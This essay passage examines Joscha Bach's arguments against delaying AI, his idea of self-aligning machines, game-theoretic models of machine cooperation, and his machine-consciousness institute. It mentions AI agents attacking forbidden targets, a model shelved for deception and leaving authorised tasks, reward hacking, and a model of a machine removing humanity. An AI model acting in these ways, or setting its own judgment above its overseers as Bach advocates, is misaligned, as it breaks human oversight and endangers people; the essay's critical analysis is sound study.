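At a risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving 20 years is about 96.1%. Building AI now gives a 90% chance of survival, so a 20-year delay improves the odds only if it cuts AI's failure probability from 10% to below about 6.3%. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving 20 years is about 81.8%, which is below 90%, so a 20-year delay worsens the odds even if it makes AI perfectly safe. A one-year delay at that rate can still improve the odds if it brings the failure probability below about 9.1%.

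The next table gives the longest delay that could be worthwhile if the extra time made AI perfectly safe. Its first column runs from 1% to 50%, the range of expert estimates of the danger that *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports. The yearly rates are still invented.

| Chance that AI built now ends in catastrophe | Other risks at 0.2% a year | Other risks at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years | 1 year |
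| 10% | 53 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 346 years | 69 years |

Depending on the inputs, it makes sense to delay AI for one year or for more than three centuries. Bach's fragility argument is in effect a claim that the yearly risk is high, but when he was asked for roughly that number, over the next 50 years, he declined to answer. A risk of 0.2% a year adds up to about 10% over 50 years, and 1% a year to about 39%.

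His statements about AI are equally hard to use. He thought a good outcome likely and a disaster that destroys life on Earth and leaves nothing behind "extremely unlikely". He thought a hostile AGI that wipes out humanity was possible but not very likely, which could mean 1% or 10%. Bach told Trazzi that mapping the possible futures mattered more than betting on one of them, though he granted that anyone who has to decide must bet. He made such a bet by advising against delaying AI, but he did not state the odds.

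Bach's critics do not support their estimates much better. Trazzi's 90% chance of death for the microbe was as unsupported as Bach's claims, and *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) quotes researchers who consider the risks real but hard to measure. The calculation also leaves out the people who would die of old age during the delay. It assumes that a collapse of civilisation would be final, although survivors might rebuild, and that a world inherited by machines would be a failure, which Bach might not accept.

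### Inevitable, or the last chance?

Bach told Trazzi that "the cat is out of the bag" and that somebody was almost certain to put the components of AGI together. He also warned Trazzi against another AI winter, when funding and interest dry up. If one came now, he said, "this might have been our last chance to build AI as a species", because humanity might not be able to sustain its technology for many more decades.

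These claims are in tension. If a pause could deprive humanity of its last chance, then people can influence whether AGI arrives, and Bach can't dismiss a slowdown as impossible. He can reconcile the two claims by saying that AGI is nearly certain as long as investment and civilisation hold up, and that a winter is unlikely but would be disastrous. This position is coherent, but it is much weaker than "inevitable" and implies that governments have some of the control he says they lack.

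The last-chance argument also needs an explanation of how a pause would become permanent. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) offers one in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. On this account, AI progress is driven by the long-run improvement of computer chips and by a surge of investment that depends on momentum. Investors take fright easily, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter", and restarting would be difficult. But chips would keep improving as long as civilisation progressed, so even on this account a pause would only delay AI. It would prevent AI permanently only if civilisation failed first, as Bach assumes it will. The last-chance argument therefore reduces to the locust argument and depends on the same missing number. It is also much more convincing against an open-ended moratorium than against a wait of a few months.

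### Bach's statements in 2025 and 2026

In a talk at CIMC in June 2025, Bach said he was "much more afraid that we don't build AI" than of building it, according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. He named climate change, supervolcanoes and humanity's inability to stay "aligned with survival" as greater threats than a runaway algorithm. He repeated that something is certain to cause human extinction eventually, but a disaster that strikes once in 50,000 years adds only 0.002% to the yearly risk.

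By 2026 he sounded more relaxed about AI itself. On The Vance Crowe Podcast's *Joscha Bach on AI, Religious War, and Cyber Animism*, recorded before CIMC's first conference in late May, he said that people should not be afraid of AI and blamed most of the fear on media companies whose business AI threatens. He went further in an undated interview, apparently from the same year, on Info-Tech Research Group's podcast *Digital Disruption*, saying that AI had turned out "a lot safer and more equitable than I thought". He had expected the first powerful systems to be expensive and restricted, with companies keeping the best for themselves, but anyone could now use very good models for $20 a month. He compared the models to idiot savants and said they improved predictably enough for people to react.

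In the same interview he called some opponents of AI "obstructionists", who support any measure that postpones the day they expect machines to kill everyone. He admitted that their argument seems to make sense to a very logical person. He said the case against it rests on a gut feeling, or on an understanding of complex systems that shows the story to be far more complicated. But complexity makes every forecast less certain, including his own that AI will turn out well.

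The good behaviour of present models is evidence against people who expected disaster early, but it leaves the risk from stronger systems largely unsettled, and not all recent evidence is reassuring. Honigsbaum describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets they had been instructed to leave alone. He compares the warnings about AI with those about "gain-of-function" experiments on dangerous viruses. Bach himself had recommended that research on conscious AI follow safety protocols like those in biotechnology. Such protocols often work by delaying research, since a laboratory may not begin a dangerous experiment until it has the right containment.

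### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

Bach's claim that the press and a few activists created the fear of AI became harder to defend in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and other company leaders agreed. In *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, Gardels (2026) asked whether to pace the technology or shut it down.

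Amodei's hopes for AI are close to Bach's. Honigsbaum reports that Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases. But Amodei worries that AI may soon build smarter versions of itself and get around human safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

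At 0.2% a year, waiting 90 days adds about 0.05 percentage points of risk from other causes. If AI's failure probability is 10%, the wait would be worthwhile if it lowered that figure to 9.95%. Bach's warning about a last chance hardly applies to waits this short, though they could add up if developers repeated them for model after model. His doubts about enforcement do apply. In the July letter, employees asked for tools because an agreement to go slowly is worth little if nobody can check whether the others are keeping it, but their letter cannot make rival governments sign such an agreement.

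A decision by OpenAI provided a test of Bach's claim that delay improves nothing. The company shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

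Customers waited a few weeks and did not get the model that had failed. This is a fair counterexample to the rhetorical question Bach put to Trazzi, at least if the later model did better on the same tests. It is weaker evidence for slowing AI as a whole, because one company held back one product after its own tests, while it continued its research and its competitors kept working. Bach could accept all of that as safety protocols. Holding back a finished model also would not help if it were already dangerous inside the laboratory, which is why Amodei's proposals also cover training.

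## Bach's alternative to controlling AI: shared purposes and machine consciousness, 2023 to 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra failed alignment tests that check whether a model meets its developer's standards. Bach thinks meeting those standards is the wrong aim for a machine that will be smarter than its developer. He wants such a machine to work out for itself what it should do, and he expects that it will choose to cooperate with people if it thinks clearly enough. This is self-alignment, in which an agent adopts shared purposes through its own insight, without reward or punishment.

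Bach rejects fixed human values as a target for alignment because he doesn't think values are fixed. In a tweet that Trazzi read out in the interview for The Inside View, Bach wrote that alignment can't work if it treats moral values as constants, and that it has to refer to the function that generates them as an agent responds to the universe and to itself. His own vegetarianism is an example. He doesn't eat cows because he doesn't have to, but he said he would to survive. A machine that treated his vegetarianism as fixed would therefore serve him badly in a famine.

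This is a good argument against installing a list of rules, but a machine has a different self and different circumstances from a person. If it applies the function to its own needs, it will get machine values. It can apply the function to human needs instead, but then it is trying to work out what people would want, and somebody has to make it care about the answer, which is the original alignment problem.

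Trazzi suggested a more modest goal, a robot that brings the coffee without breaking the vase or killing the baby. When he asked whether Bach agreed that this would be a good outcome, Bach started talking about the political compass.

### Reward, punishment and lying

Developers shape their models partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. Bach compares this to bringing up children by threats. He told Trazzi that people lie either to get ahead of an opponent or because they fear punishment for telling the truth. He thinks developers are giving their models the second reason to lie. As a German he had learned about both communism and fascism, and he did not expect the best possible world from people who behave well only because somebody rewards or punishes them.

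Trazzi replied that training always applies some pressure, so the question is which pressure to apply. He asked whether there was anything Bach would punish his own children for. "Yes, of course," Bach said. His family is non-violent, but he said this rests on the parents' monopoly on violence, which they had used only once. His account of East Germany, where he grew up, is also awkward for his argument. On the podcast Manifold in 2024, he told the physicist Steve Hsu that the state had motivated people mostly with moral slogans, and that its big factories were inefficient because nobody had anything at stake. Bach would presumably distinguish slogans from insight, but by his account moral appeals without incentives worked badly there.

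AI researchers call a closely related problem reward hacking. A model learns whatever earns a high score, which sometimes means fooling the grader instead of doing the task. This supports Bach's complaint about reward, but he did not tell Trazzi how to train a model without reward, so there is no working alternative to compare with reward-based training.

### Deriving the longest game

Bach uses the prisoner's dilemma, which also traps his locusts, to explain why a free machine would cooperate. In this game, a player defects by acting selfishly at the other's expense. Bach gave Trazzi no numbers, so to make the argument exact, the table shows what one player gets in a round under the usual textbook payoffs.

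| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, both players defect and get 1 each. Bach's solution is to repeat the game without end, so that each player must consider how the other will behave later. Suppose both cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Let *δ* be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It combines the player's patience with the chance that there will be a next round.

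Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*).

Defecting now is worth 5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperation holds if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. A player who values future payoffs as much as present ones will cooperate if there is at least a 50% chance of meeting again. Bach puts the idea more personally, asking how two people would treat each other if they had to face each other for eternity.

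The result is sound, but the players cooperate because they fear permanent defection, which is a severe punishment. The longest game therefore can't by itself support a morality without reward and punishment.

Bach also said that in a game with a known end, such as the board game Diplomacy, one should perhaps defect in the last round. Trazzi objected that people die, so all their games end. Bach answered that the purpose of a life is to carry agency into the future, and that he belongs to a family line "that exists vertically through time". If the player is a family or a civilisation, nobody knows which round is the last. This answers Trazzi's objection for humans, but a machine might count only other machines as its family.

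Cooperation is not the only stable result. If each player expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating, however patient they are. An unequal arrangement can also be stable. Suppose a machine defects every second round while people cooperate every time. The machine averages 4 points a round and people average 1.5. If any departure from this pattern brings permanent defection, which gives each side only 1 point a round, people do better to tolerate it. Neither side gains by breaking the arrangement when both value the next round at least 0.85 times as much as the current one. At 0.5, the arrangement is no longer stable. Looking further ahead therefore makes some kinds of exploitation more stable.

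Bach expects a better outcome because he regards suffering and violence as forms of friction, which he thinks growing complexity tends to reduce. But a machine could also end its friction with people by getting rid of them.

### When one player can do without the other

The derivation assumes that the injured player is still there to retaliate. Suppose instead that a machine can defect once, remove humanity for good, and then earn *x* points in every later round by itself. Cooperation now holds only if

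*δ* ≥ 2/(5 − *x*)

If the machine would earn 1 point alone, the threshold is 0.5, as before. It rises to about 0.67 at 2 points and 0.8 at 2.5. At 3 points or more, no weight below 1 is enough. Above 3 points, a more patient machine is a greater threat because it has more to gain from having the planet to itself. In this model, people would be safe only if the machine were better off with them than without them.

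Bach's favourite example of a short game, cancer, has the same gap. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that cancer plays a shorter game than the organism it grows in and usually dies when it has killed its host. He mentioned an exception, the infectious cancers of Tasmanian devils, which can move to a new animal. A machine that could run its own power stations and chip factories would be more like these cancers, because it would not depend on what it destroyed.

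Bach has two partial answers. The first, which he gave to Hsu, is that people can use more AI to solve the problems created by bad actors or rogue AI, and that those who want to destroy will lose as long as they are outnumbered by players who want to build and think long term. This would work if no single machine or alliance could defeat all the others. It is less reassuring if the machines find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people, which was the second of the two bad outcomes Leahy described in the debate.

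Bach's second answer is to start small. When Trazzi asked how anyone could prove that an AGI will love humans without risking their lives on it, Bach said it was not a good idea to "wake up the internet" and hope. He would rather build something like a cat, which is autonomous but has a strong incentive to cooperate with people because otherwise it would have to find its own food. A small system would also do less damage if it went wrong, and researchers could learn from it.

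What they learned might not carry over to a superhuman machine. A cat cooperates because its *x* is low, and the machine's *x* might not be. In Rutt's *EP 334 Worldviews*, Bach said that cats are less intelligent than people but better at training people than people are at training cats. If a less intelligent partner can already get its way with people, they have little reason to expect to control a more intelligent one.

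### God and the meeting of free minds

Bach wants AI to align itself with God rather than with humanity. He told Trazzi that people are a "transient and egotistical and stupid species" and are basically paperclip maximizers, like the hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips because nobody gave it a better goal.

Bach uses "god" to mean a model of an agent that runs on several brains, just as a self is a model of an agent that runs on one. His example is the Dalai Lama, whom he calls a form of government. When one Dalai Lama dies, advisers choose another person and teach him who he is, so the god lives in one brain after another. Other gods live in many brains at once. A family becomes such an agent when its members stop asking what they want from it and ask what it needs them to do. The same can happen with a village, a company or a civilisation. God in the singular is the end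 of this series, and Bach defined it for Rutt as "the global optimum of collectively enacted agency". It is the best agent that cooperating agents could form, and so the one able to pursue the longest-term goals.

Rutt thought this sounded pragmatic and asked whether the top level really shapes what happens lower down. Bach said people have to put it into practice. He distrusts politicians who claim to serve humanity but don't maintain a good relationship with their own children.

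This is a reasonable test of character, but an optimum also needs a measure. Bach's measures are lasting as long as possible, controlling more of the future and maintaining complexity. A machine civilisation with no people might score well on all three. Facts about what lasts can't settle whether that would be good, for the reason raised in his dispute with Leahy over "is" and "ought".

Bach is optimistic because he expects free minds to agree. He told Trazzi that if people could upload themselves, shed their limitations and draw on all human knowledge, they would arrive at nearly the same perspective wherever they had started. An uploaded Trazzi, he said, would not be very different from an uploaded Yudkowsky or Bach. If an AI that had freed itself in this way could love people and relate to them, Bach said, "it might decide to keep us around".

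This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, the view that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bach's best evidence against the thesis is what he called the universality hypothesis in his conversation with Hsu. It holds that any sufficiently general learner, given enough data and computing power, ends up with an equivalent model. He first encountered the idea in the work of Chris Olah, who studied vision networks and found that networks of different designs learn the same features. A team around Tomaso Poggio at MIT had found similarities between such networks and the brain's visual cortex. Bach wondered whether a system trained for long enough on everything a person senses and does would become that person.

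But the evidence concerns models of the world, and two generals with the same accurate map can want opposite results. To imitate a person perfectly, a system would have to capture what the person wants as well as what they know. It would learn those wants from that person's data, though, so a system trained on somebody else's data would learn different ones.

Bach himself gave Rutt a good reason to doubt convergence. He said that his behaviour depends much more on his particular needs as an organism, such as wanting a cup of coffee or a life partner, than on any general principle of minimising surprise. Machines with different needs should then behave differently. Bach's answer is that a free mind can rewrite its needs, but it must use some standard to choose the new ones, and the orthogonality thesis applies to that standard too.

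Bach also sees a danger in minds that can rewrite themselves. He told Hsu that a person who could edit their own feelings too early might opt out of the goals of evolution, so they would need wisdom first. An AI might be able to edit its own code long before it had that wisdom.

### From an "AI consciousness initiative" to CIMC

In 2023 Trazzi asked what Bach would do if he knew AGI would arrive on 1 January 2028. Bach said people should probably be building "an AI consciousness initiative". He worried that AIs would be at war with each other and with people before they could understand whether they should cooperate. Each would be so short of resources that the planet would get "basically formatted" before anything interesting grew back. If an AI could understand its own situation while it was still small, Bach suggested, it might see that it should cooperate.

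In October 2024 he discussed the idea on Daniel Faggella's interview series about "worthy successors" to humanity, meaning posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future. The episode, *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, was the sixth and last of the series. This framing is far from Leahy's. It also differs from that of Bach's initiative, which was meant to produce a partner, because a successor could be worthy without preserving humanity.

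Bach was then AI strategist at Liquid AI, a company whose models can run on smaller hardware. He said on Manifold that consciousness research was best done outside the existing companies. Some of their staff wanted to do it, he said, but the companies had political and business reasons to avoid it. Hsu agreed that a manager trying to raise the next ten billion dollars would not want such a project at the company. The Foresight Institute lists a talk by Bach on CIMC at its 2024 Vision Weekend. CIMC launched in spring 2025, when Hikari Sorensen joined as a researcher (Lifeboat Foundation's *Hikari Sorensen* gives April). Rutt, CIMC's chairman emeritus, introduced Bach as its founder, chairman and chief scientist, while Deep Tech Week's May 2026 profile, *California Institute for Machine Consciousness*, lists him as "Vision and Direction lead and Board Director".

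CIMC works from the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) states it as the claim that consciousness is a functional property of computational systems capable of second-order perception, regardless of what they are made of. Second-order perception means perceiving that one perceives, which the institute thinks makes a mind more coherent. Bach explained the idea to Hsu by comparing the brain to a dark room full of puppies that can only bark at one another. None of them knows what the whole organism is doing, and they get fed only if they develop a common language. In this view, consciousness is part of how the brain's parts come to agree.

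CIMC's researchers study the theory, groups of simple units that organise themselves, and complete cognitive architectures. The institute's *Foundational White Paper* proposes to test its ideas by building systems and analysing their internal workings, since outward behaviour is a poor guide. This would also be useful for coexistence, because a developer who could see whether a system has a model of itself and of others would not have to rely on the system's assurances.

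The step from consciousness to cooperation is much weaker, since human conquerors were conscious too. Bach told Rutt that a self-driving Waymo car does not need consciousness like ours, because its training gives it coherence by other means. If so, a dangerous AI probably doesn't need it either, and CIMC's research would offer little protection against the golems that Bach expects developers to build first. Bach also told Hsu that a self-improving AI might be conscious only at an intermediate stage, and leave that stage much faster than people do. By the time it was most powerful, it might have lost the capacity that is supposed to let it relate to people.

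### Objections to building conscious machines

Few writers on alignment or AI welfare seem to have answered Bach by name, and nobody prominent appears to have published a detailed criticism of the longest game. Trazzi's objections are still the fullest reply. Others have raised the same problems without mentioning Bach. PRISM's *Confronting a Future with Conscious Machines* describes a discussion in which participants asked how people could make sure that conscious machines would be kind to them, and how to "install" human morals in the machines. Bach would reject the word "install", but his proposal still needs an answer to the first question.

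Segerdahl, who writes for a research ethics centre's blog, asks in a post on the philosopher Kathinka Evers whether people should instead hope that conscious AI, if it were possible, would *not* share human values. Bach would probably say yes, given his low opinion of humans. But a machine that rejects the worst human values may also reject the ones that protect humans.

A separate objection is that a conscious machine might suffer, and its owner could copy it a million times. The list of questions for the AICE Symposium of July 2026 included whether there should be a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had called for one in 2021. Bach told Hsu that the modern obsession with good and bad experiences is strange, and that it matters more to give a system control over what it feels. Such control would help if it worked, but the first conscious systems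 might be able to suffer before they could control it. Bach's warning against editing one's feelings too early is also a reason to withhold that control from an immature mind.

It may be hard to know when the problem has begun. Bach thinks it is very difficult to test decisively for consciousness. He mentioned the Google chatbot that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it had meditated for hours and described how it perceived the room, although it could not perceive one. The University of Sussex's *Call for abstracts* for a 2026 workshop warns that consciousness research could produce either systems with real moral standing or a very persuasive illusion of it. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) adds a political difficulty: some people may form bonds with AI systems while others find the idea that they are conscious absurd. People would then have trouble agreeing on whether AI systems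 were conscious beings with whom they could share purposes.

CIMC included ethics and governance in the programme of its first conference, held in Berkeley in May 2026 and announced in its *MC0001*. Bach accepted in his conversation with Hsu that work on machine consciousness would "rightfully" meet a lot of cultural opposition. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, propose rules that research organisations could adopt voluntarily or funders could impose. They add that different principles will be necessary once people learn to build systems they can confidently expect to be conscious. CIMC is trying to learn how to build such systems.
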